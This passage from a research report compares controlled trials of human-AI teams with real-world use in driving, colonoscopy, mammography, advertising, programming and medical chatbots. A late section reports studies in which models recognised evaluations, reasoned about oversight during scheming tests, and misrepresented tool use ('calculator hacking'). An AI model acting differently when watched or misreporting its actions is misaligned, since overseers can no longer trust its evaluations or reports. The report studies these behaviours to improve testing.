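Other response times from real cars are also shorter than those from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. However, manufacturers' figures may come largely from professionals. Eriksson cites a 2015 report in which Google's test drivers, whose job was to watch for failures, took 0.84 seconds on average.

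The Tesla comparison also provides no evidence about emergencies. Drivers always took over at their own pace, and the requests came at least every 45 seconds, so no driver could have been very surprised by one.

### Results that did not replicate

Three years later, Eriksson was working at Volvo Cars and seemed less confident in simulators. *Transitions in Automated Driving*, Eriksson's talk for the European research project L3Pilot, included the line "Our results don't replicate with sim studies." The slides don't name a study or give any data. Two Volvo studies fit the remark, one funded by L3Pilot and the other co-authored by Eriksson, but it is an inference that the remark refers to either of them.

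*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports on the L3Pilot study, which tested 17 Volvo employees on a test track. To imitate automation, a person in the back seat drove while the participants played a game on a tablet. Their car followed another at up to about 70 km/h. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, it signalled them to take over. Five to seven seconds later, the car in front changed lanes, revealing a row of traffic cones that they had to steer around.

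In earlier simulator experiments, people who had just taken over from automation responded late, and some crashed. There were no crashes on the test track. After automation, drivers began steering slightly earlier than when they had driven manually throughout, with 3.2 to 3.4 seconds left before the cones instead of 3.0, but they also drove a little faster and accelerated harder. After the longer period of automation, four of the 17 drivers failed to switch it off at their first attempt because they did not hold the buttons down long enough.

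Drivers may have done better on the track because it was more realistic, but Pipkorn and colleagues point out that the task there was also easier. The simulator drivers discovered the obstacle when the request came, typically while travelling at more than 100 km/h. The track drivers had several seconds to get ready and had practised with the same cones.

In the other study, *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023), 20 people drove in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, again with simulated automation. Their manual driving after taking over was almost unaffected, but none of the takeovers was critical.

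If Eriksson meant these studies, the remark is a fair warning against assuming that every takeover goes as badly as a sudden emergency in a simulator. It is not evidence that simulators exaggerate the danger of emergencies, because neither study included one. To test that, researchers would have to expose drivers to the same sudden failure in a simulator and on a track. De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would allow this in a real car without extreme precautions, such as inflatable obstacles.

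### Takeovers in everyday driving

Recordings of ordinary driving include takeovers that no experimenter arranged. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars. In many of these, the driver was turning, changing lane or stopping at a light. The researchers excluded those cases and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car.

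When drivers braked or steered, they started before the automation switched off in 65.6 percent of cases. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake often switches the system off, so starting early does not mean that drivers anticipated trouble. These cases show why takeover time, as experimenters define it, is hard to apply to everyday driving, where there is often no takeover request to measure from.

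In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 percent of these cases, it reached a lower point in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The danger took a median of about two seconds to pass. A test that ended at the driver's first action would miss the most dangerous moment.

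Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases. In 43 percent, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In one example, the car barely slowed during most of the approach, and then the driver braked sharply. The driver may have been waiting to see whether the car would brake by itself. Driving manually does not require a person to judge what an automated system will do, but a doctor working with an AI has to do this all the time.

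These recordings probably make supervision look more successful than it is, because they start from moments when the automation switched off. They may leave out cases where a driver should have intervened and never did. Many of the recordings also came from volunteers who use openpilot, an open-source driving system, and who may know more about automation than most car owners.

### Growing used to the system

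Repeated use can make people better at taking over but less prepared to do so. In the San Francisco study, drivers resumed control faster as they gained experience, but most also began to do other things while the automation was on. The drivers on the test track who fumbled with the buttons would probably have learned to use them within a few days. A short test with many takeovers gives people this practice, but not the long trouble-free periods in which they might stop paying attention.

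A single drive cannot show how far attention falls over weeks or months. Measuring that requires long recordings, such as those from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, listed by Wang and Zhou, that covered 122 participants and 511,000 miles. Even a record that large would contain few rare failures. If automation had driven every mile at an average of 40 miles an hour, it would have been on for about 13,000 hours. A failure that happens once in a thousand hours would have occurred about 13 times, enough to study some cases closely but not to estimate how often drivers cope.

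Researchers can measure attention much more easily, for instance by recording where drivers look. The hospital could record how long doctors spend on the AI's advice and how often they open the patient's notes before accepting it. If those checks became rarer over six months, the hospital would have a warning before any patient was harmed. But it would not know how many mistakes the missing checks would have caught, particularly if doctors' own diagnostic skill was declining too.

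### Testing people with good and bad AI advice

If failures are too rare to wait for, evaluators can at least report them separately. Researchers at Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing for this purpose. It puts people and an AI through increasingly difficult cases and measures their joint performance when the AI does well, moderately and badly. According to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, the aim is to find the conditions in which a team's performance collapses. CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing* reports that the developers had used the method in four fields by 2021.

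AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports a hospital test in which the developers asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant more concern for patients who had an emergency and less for those who did not. Participants worked without AI, with an AI estimate of emergency risk, with AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both.

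Participants distinguished the two kinds of patient 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the AI's estimates were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when the estimates were most misleading. At 100 percent worse, participants could no longer tell the patients apart, and beyond that they were more concerned about the wrong ones. Adding the notes to the estimates made no significant difference.

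The AI performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, so the team should have been able to correct those errors, but participants followed the misleading estimates. The developers' later analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

Almost all the participants were students, and no patient depended on their ratings. Experienced nurses might resist bad advice better, as experienced radiologists did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. But if the AI had been accurate in most of the ten cases, a single average would have hidden the problem.

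### Adjusting the results to real failure rates

Separate results are useful because the hospital can combine them in the proportions that it expects in use:

expected effect = (share of strong cases × effect in them) + (share of middling cases × effect) + (share of poor cases × effect)

This is called reweighting. The hospital can estimate the shares without testing any people, by running the AI on old cases with known patient outcomes.

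The developers' article does not give a real-world failure rate or a figure for middling cases. The table is therefore based on the assumption that every estimate is either as accurate as the best in the test or as misleading as the worst. A second assumption is that all the percentages refer to the same level of performance without AI. The middle column combines the smallest gain with the largest loss (53 and −120 percent), and the last column the largest gain with the smallest loss (67 and −96 percent).

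| Misleading estimates | Average effect, pessimistic | Average effect, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −33.5% | −14.5% |
| 25% | +10% | +26% |
| 10% | +36% | +51% |
| 1% | +51% | +65% |
| 0.1% | +53% | +67% |

For example, if 10 percent of the estimates are misleading, the pessimistic figure is 0.9 × 53 − 0.1 × 120, or about 36. The AI stops helping on average once the share of misleading estimates reaches somewhere between 31 and 41 percent. A test in which half were misleading would make the AI look harmful, even though it would be very helpful if only 1 percent were.

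The average still gives every point of performance equal weight. If 1 percent of estimates are misleading, the pessimistic figures give total gains of about 52 points and total losses of 1.2. The AI would do more harm than good only if a point lost in a misleading case mattered more than about 44 times as much as a point gained in an accurate one. That is possible if the gains mostly concern patients whom nurses would have treated correctly anyway, while the losses include overlooked emergencies.

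Reweighting adjusts the test results to match how often the AI fails in real use, but it assumes that people respond to each failure as they did in the test. If people respond differently when failures are rare, the estimate will be wrong even if the failure rate is correct.

The earlier example of the two bell curves shows how wrong reweighting could be. Suppose doctors test an AI that is wrong in half the cases, and they overlook 11 percent of its errors and reject 11 percent of its correct answers. In use, the AI is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 cases. Reweighting predicts that doctors will overlook about one of those errors and reject about 105 correct answers. But if they respond to the rarity of errors by demanding more evidence before they reject an answer, as in the example, they will overlook about three errors and reject only 23 correct answers. The reweighted forecast would overstate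 both safety and the amount of good advice wasted.

Surprise at the AI's errors might add less harm for the nurses, because they already followed its worst estimates so closely that their judgements were about as bad as chance or worse. People who catch most of the AI's errors in a test could do much worse once they stop expecting errors.

### Keeping failures unexpected

An evaluator can make a failure more surprising by giving each person only one, after a long run of good advice, but a precise estimate then requires many people. Even with 100 doctors, if 30 caught the error, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 21 to 39 percent. If each doctor worked for two hours before the failure, those 100 observations would take 200 hours of doctors' time. Giving each doctor five failures would produce 500 observations, but after the first failure the doctors would be watching for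 more. An evaluator who has already run a test with several failures per person can still analyse each person's first failure separately.

Participants may still be suspicious because they know they are in a study. The hospital could instead mix old cases with known AI errors into doctors' ordinary work, as a clinic could mix in old mammograms to measure the effect of stakes.

Planted errors would also change how doctors work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a set of experiments that tried several remedies for the prevalence effect. The only remedy that helped people find more rare targets added short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. If the hospital planted errors for a month and then stopped, it would probably overestimate how many of the AI's own mistakes its doctors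 would catch afterwards. If it planted them permanently, the measurement would reflect how its doctors normally work, and they might catch more of the AI's mistakes.

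## Trials of human-AI teams compared with results from real use

Free choice, higher stakes and rare failures could each make the hospital's forecast wrong. Researchers have measured similar teams both in tests and in real use in only a few fields, but those results give some idea of how wrong the forecast would be when all three factors act together.

### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scales. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Similarly, physicians using AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better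 than unaided physicians but not better than the AI alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73 percent of the time on two different tasks. People classified 81 percent of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90 percent with the AI. When they judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

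Very little of this evidence can have come from real use. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments, user studies, crowdsourced studies and laboratory studies, and they included only papers that measured how well people and AI performed together and how well each performed alone. Hospitals and companies rarely collect all three figures. The researchers warn that the tasks and set-ups may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

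In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the earlier analysis to cover generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Hardly any of the studies were in the earlier analysis, so the pattern seems to hold from one generation of AI to the next. But both analyses cover experiments, so their agreement doesn't show whether the pattern holds in real use.

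In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, a possible sign of selective publication. Selective publication would distort the estimated gain, which a hospital would use to decide whether to buy an assistant.

### Finding polyps

Colonoscopy provides the best-documented comparison. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera while software marks possible polyps on the screen. Researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Patients of doctors with high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

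Controlled trials have mostly been favourable. According to the review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, Soleymanjahi and colleagues combined 44 randomised trials in 2024 and found that the software raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. The risk ratio, the rate with the software divided by the rate without it, was 1.21 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28). In trials where patients had two examinations in a row, the share of adenomas missed in the first examination fell from 35.3 to 16.1 percent with the software. A later analysis of 48 trials, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, found risk ratios from 1.15 to 1.26 for the three systems with the best evidence.

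Researchers at Stanford University then tried the software much as an ordinary buyer would, making it available to doctors in their routine work for three months. The doctors received the standard start-up training, and the researchers avoided doing anything else that might change the doctors' behavior. The researchers expected detection to improve, especially among doctors with low detection rates, but *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (2023) reports that it did not. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues add in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* that several other trials in routine practice also failed to reproduce the earlier benefit.

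Patel and colleagues, in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, combined eight non-randomised studies of real-world use, with 9,782 patients. Doctors found an adenoma in 44 percent of examinations with the software and 38 percent without it (risk ratio 1.11, interval 0.97 to 1.28). They conclude that the software does not improve detection in real-world use and question whether the trial results generalise.

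That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. The interval includes both no benefit and the 21 percent increase found in the controlled trials, and the difference between the two risk ratios could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.26). The best single guess is that the benefit in routine use is about half as large as in the trials, but the evidence for that is weak. Patel and colleagues rate the certainty of their results as very low.

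There are reasons to expect a smaller benefit in routine use than in trials. Doctors in a trial know when the software is on, because they can see its marks. Patel and colleagues, quoted by MDedge, argue that doctors in a highly controlled trial feel pressure to show that the software works, whereas in routine practice they use it as they like. The researchers also acknowledge that, without random assignment, the patients examined with the software in routine studies may have had more or fewer adenomas than those examined without it.

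Randomised trials in ordinary clinics avoid that problem, although the doctors still know they are in a study. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports such a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, and *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports another at five outpatient centres. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a third trial, at four Danish centres, which assigned patients by a method that was not fully random. The risk ratios in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

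| Setting | Patients | Detection rate without software | With software | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hospitals | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% | 1.02 (0.81–1.27) |
| Five outpatient centres | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% | 1.05 (0.87–1.26) |
| Four Danish centres | 795 | 46.6% | 59.1% | 1.27 (1.11–1.45) |

Simple pooling of the first two trials gives a risk ratio of 1.04, and adding the Danish trial raises it to 1.15. A reviewer who read only two of the three trials could reach the opposite conclusion from one who read all three. Other results are also mixed. The Hospitalist reports a randomised trial in which a different system made no significant difference, particularly in community settings. But *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* (Ham, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared matched patients at one Korean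 hospital and found that the software helped.

Neither the detection rate without the software nor the doctors' experience explains the pattern. The Danish centres had the highest adenoma detection rate without the software of the three in the table, and they gained the most. Experienced doctors gained significantly in Denmark, while the ten doctors at the outpatient centres, all with more than ten years' experience, did not. The software may still help less where doctors already find most adenomas. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on 1,356 people in such settings. The trial could show only that detection was no worse with the software, apart from a gain in one exploratory subgroup.

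A higher detection rate may not mean fewer cancers. The gain that Hsu and colleagues found came mostly from very small adenomas and led to more frequent check-ups. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* (2023) reports on a trial of 3,213 people with a positive stool test, in which the software did not help doctors find more of the advanced growths that matter most.

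### Two generations of mammography software

US regulators approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. In a study Freer and Ulissey published in 2001, radiologists at a community breast centre read 12,860 mammograms without the software, then looked at its marks and decided again. They found 41 cancers before seeing the marks and 8 more afterwards, an increase of 20 percent.

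Results from routine screening were very different. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 American mammograms read with such software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it. The 107 radiologists who had worked both ways caught a significantly smaller share of cancers with the software than they did without it.

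The design of the 2001 study probably contributed to the mismatch. Its radiologists read each image fully before seeing the software's marks, so the marks could add cancers to those already found but could hardly remove any. In routine work, a radiologist who expects the software to point out anything suspicious might read less carefully, or might dismiss a doubtful area because the software has not marked it. Comparing a reading made with the marks to an earlier reading of the same image cannot detect either habit. A similar limitation applies to the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial who answered before consulting the AI.

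Other controlled tests have found less benefit from AI assistance. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring about an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but giving them its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident and fell when it was unsure. Moehring attributes this to the radiologists giving the AI too little weight overall and treating its assessment as independent evidence, even though it came from the same image they were looking at. A hospital relying on this result would not have expected much benefit from using the software.

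The newer mammography systems have done better in use. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with an AI system that sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 percent.

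Two screening programmes then reported results from routine use. In Germany, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed about 463,000 women at 12 sites, where radiologists chose whether to read each mammogram with AI support. After adjusting for differences between the women screened with and without AI, they estimated that the cancer detection rate was 17.6 percent higher with AI, with an interval from 5.7 to 30.8 percent. In the Danish capital region, Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) compared screening before and after the region introduced an AI system. Detection rose 17 percent, from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women.

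The effect had the same direction in real use both times. It may have been smaller, but the German interval includes the Swedish figure, and a before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes in a screening programme. Unlike most trials, the Swedish trial also took place within a working screening programme, which should have helped it to predict real use well. The radiologists had real patients, cancer was as rare as usual, and a missed tumour had its usual consequences.

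### Advertisements for a real audience

In a business study, *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) followed the same advertisements from an online experiment to the market. They asked 2,234 Americans to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, working with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o that could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. In 40 minutes, people with the AI produced 50 percent more advertisements each than people in human pairs. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment does not show how much either kind of partner adds.

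Another 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales for the quality of the text, the appeal of the image and how likely they were to click. In early 2025, the researchers ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks.

| Measure | Human-AI teams compared with human pairs |
|---|---|
| Rating of text | 0.32 points higher |
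| Rating of image | 0.14 points lower |
| Rated likelihood of clicking | 0.01 points lower, not significant |
| Click rate on X | 1% lower, not significant (from 6% lower to 4% higher) |
| Cost per click on X | $0.12 higher, not significant (average cost $7.53) |

The two kinds of team tied on the rated likelihood of clicking, which correctly predicted a tie in the actual click rate. The interval for the click rate is narrow enough to rule out a large difference. The text ratings alone would have wrongly predicted that the human-AI teams would win.

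The ratings were much less useful for picking individual advertisements. An extra point in the text rating was associated with a click rate about 3.5 percent higher. Since only about 0.14 percent of appearances led to a click, that is roughly five more clicks per 100,000 appearances. Image ratings had no significant relationship with the click rate. The rated likelihood of clicking also had no significant relationship with it in models that included the text and image ratings, but it overlaps heavily with those ratings and might predict clicks to some extent by itself.

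Noise could account for some of this. Each advertisement had about four ratings and drew about four clicks, so its score and its measured success were both unreliable. X also shows each advertisement to people who are likely to respond, which might hide some of the differences in quality.

Ju and Aral estimate that the AI's better text raised the click rate by about 1 percent, but that something else cancelled out this gain, which would explain the tie. However, they did not randomise the quality of the text, so teams that wrote better text may also have made their advertisements better in ways the raters did not score. An advertiser choosing between the two kinds of team would in any case care about total clicks, which did not differ.

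The link between particular ratings and clicks is also uncertain. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, analysed human-AI advertisements from the same campaign and found nearly the reverse. Higher-rated images went with more clicks, and higher-rated text went with cheaper clicks. Ju and Aral state that human-AI teams made all 2,000 advertisements, which conflicts with the other paper's account. They also report 651 participants with an average of 1.77 advertisements each, which gives only about 1,150. It would be unwise to rely on either result about which rating matters until someone resolves the discrepancy.

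Few business experiments follow the work this far. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) report what they call a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble. The participants spent a working day on real problems from their own business units, and individuals with AI produced proposals as good as those of two-person teams without it. Company leaders would see the best proposals, which gave participants a reason to try hard. But the researchers compared evaluators' scores for the proposals, not sales of the resulting products. By this report's definitions, the study was a controlled test with unusually realistic tasks and stakes.

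### Programmers in an experiment and at work

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023) reports one of the best-known figures about AI and productivity. It comes from an early experiment with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type. The researchers asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished in 55.8 percent less time than those without it.

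Cui, Demirer and colleagues later analysed three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot during their normal work. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26 percent more tasks per week, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

These two figures are in different units. Someone who needs 55.8 percent less time for each task can complete 126 percent more tasks in an hour, so the gain at work was only about a fifth of the gain in the experiment. The experiment may still have measured coding accurately, but employers wanted a forecast for the whole job, and developers also spend time in meetings, reading other people's code and working out what to build. If the kind of coding in the experiment took up 37 percent of their week, and Copilot sped it up by as much as in the experiment,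 they would complete 26 percent more tasks overall.

Both results concern early versions of a tool that has since changed greatly. Newer results still vary, and in METR's two trials even the direction of the estimated effect changed within a year.

### Cases with only one half of the comparison

Some well-known studies compare two tests, though they seem to compare a test with real use. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than the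 people without them.

The chatbots had the medical knowledge they needed, but people often left out important details and did not always choose the right condition when a chatbot mentioned it. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted how real people would perform.

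The gap is further evidence that the AI's score alone does not predict the team's. It is weaker evidence about patients, because nobody in the study was ill. Someone with chest pain can answer a chatbot's follow-up questions from experience, while a participant has only the information in a paragraph. A sick person may also be frightened and less able to describe the problem clearly. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more. The study also used chatbots from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that people leave out.

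Child welfare has the opposite gap. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Staff were more likely to override the score when it was wrong than when it was right, even though they hadn't been told about the fault.

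No trial had tested Allegheny County's call screeners with wrong scores beforehand. The nearest comparison is the experiment in which nursing students followed an AI's misleading estimates. A prediction for Allegheny County based on that result would have been too pessimistic. The screeners were experienced, had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score, and knew that a child might be in danger. Any of these could explain the difference.

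Later work in the same county also suggests that staff did more than follow the score. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap shows that staff changed the results, but not whether they chose the right families to investigate.

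### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Five comparisons are too few to estimate a typical gap between trials and real use, and none involves a doctor discussing a diagnosis with a chatbot. The teams also differed in ways other than setting. The Swedish and German radiologists used different AI systems and procedures, and the programmers in the Copilot experiment were mostly freelancers, unlike the company developers. Any of these differences could hide an effect of the setting or be mistaken for one. Only the advertising study followed the same work from the test to the market.

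Selective publication probably makes trials look like worse predictors than they are. Suppose ten companies test similar products that all have the same modest benefit, and only the three with the luckiest results publish them. When hospitals later measure those three products in use, the benefit will seem to shrink, even if conditions in the trials and the hospitals are equivalent. But hospitals that abandon a disappointing system rarely publish a paper about it, so some of the largest gaps between trial results and real use may be missing from the record.

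The table lists the cases, including the two with only one half of the comparison.

| Case | Controlled test | Real use | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp detection | Adenomas found in 21% more examinations | 11% more, not significant | Probably the direction; the size is uncertain |
| Mammography, older software | 20% more cancers found | No improvement | Neither direction nor size |
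| Mammography, recent AI | 29% more cancers found | 17–18% more | Direction; perhaps not the full size |
| Advertisements | Human-AI teams and human pairs tied on rated likelihood of clicking | Tied on click rate | The tie between teams, but little about single advertisements |
| Coding with Copilot | 126% more output per hour on one task | 26% more tasks per week | Direction, with about a fifth of the size |
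| Health advice from chatbots | Right condition named in 95% of cases by chatbots alone, under 35% by people using them | Not measured | Unknown |
| Child welfare scores | Not measured | Staff overrode wrong scores more often than right ones | Unknown |

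## How the AI, its users and the alternatives change after the test

The time between a trial and real use could also explain part of the gaps in these cases. A road changes little in the year after a simulator study, but in that time the hospital's assistant, the doctors' skill with AI and the other chatbots they use may all change.

A better model can increase the assistant's benefit by raising the score with it, while a better free chatbot can reduce that benefit by raising the score without it.

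### Updates during and after a study

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people about uplift studies, usually randomised experiments that measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance. The team, led from the American research organisation RAND, approached 53 people and held the interviews in July and August 2025. The interviewees had worked on 16 studies, most often about biological risks, with a median of 110 participants. Interviews like these can reveal problems that published papers leave out, but not how common each problem is, especially since 14 of the 16 interviewees worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company.

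The researchers sorted the answers into nine problems and judged that only one was truly new with language models: the AI can change during a study without anyone telling the people running it. One interviewee was designing a cybersecurity experiment around models that could run code and install software. The models later began to refuse more requests, and the team could not get the earlier version back.

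Suppose the AI is updated one month into a three-month trial, and the gain from using it rises from 4 points to 10. If everyone gets the update at once, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the average gain over the trial will be about 8 points, which is wrong for both versions. If some participants get the update before others, people in the same group will be using different versions of the AI at the same time.

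### Models that recognise a test

People in a trial know that it is a trial, and an AI may be able to tell too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave the company's GPT-5.2 model records of sessions and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. The model identified at least 98.9 percent of the sessions from standard evaluations and mistook about 5 percent of real ChatGPT conversations for evaluations. It usually recognized the evaluations by their format, for example because the questions looked like an exam.

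A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works. However, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62 to 76 percent of sessions in evaluations designed to reveal scheming or cheating, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations. None of this shows that an assistant gives doctors better advice in a trial than on a ward. But written vignettes look a lot like exam questions, so real notes with the patients' names removed would be a safer choice for the hospital's test.

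### A forecast checked after release

Williams and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI could predict how often a new model would misbehave. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. After the release, the researchers counted the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model.

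When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. Predicted and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of bad behaviour are consistently far more common than others across models.

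For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main predictions before looking at the real rates. The predictions did not beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, but for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially.

The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer with a safety threshold of 10 per 100,000 would have relied on this forecast to release a model that exceeded the threshold.

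To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 through the same procedure with its own real conversations. The results still differed from real use, so the largest errors came mostly from the software around the model rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of that software, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. More realism would probably have helped here, though it often did not help in driving simulators.

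Behaviour also drifted between releases. For the median category, the rate varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during this time, and users may have changed what they asked. A hospital that repeats its checks only when the version number changes could miss such drift.

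Old test material is another source of error. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Age may not be the only reason, because the older conversations came from people who had agreed to publish their chats in return for free access.

These forecasts are about the AI's replies, not human-AI teams. The procedure keeps the users' words fixed, so it cannot show whether a new model would lead people to ask different questions or miss more of its mistakes.

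### Users who gain skill

A trial may underestimate an AI's benefit because the participants are still learning to use it. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first and much more after six months of learning. If the hospital's trial included many novices, the gain could grow after the purchase even if the model stayed the same.

Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers had been programming for an average of 12 years, but they had used AI to program for only 19 months and AI agents for seven. The median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027.

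The survey does not show how much of the rise came from skill, because the tools improved over the same period. People with more experience with AI reported larger gains, but people who gain more from AI also have more reason to keep using it. The estimates may also be too high. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

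Evaluators can reduce this problem by training participants before the test, or by measuring their experience with AI and reporting results separately for beginners and regular users. The hospital could then use the regular users' results to forecast its second year with the assistant. It should not rely on those results too heavily, because people who took up AI early may differ from colleagues who had to be persuaded.

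### Doctors who may lose skill

Users can also get worse at working without the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The table covers the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

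| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. One explanation is that doctors who are used to on-screen marks search less carefully when the marks are missing.

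But the study was observational, and anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. If the software was responsible, it may have changed their habits, which would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

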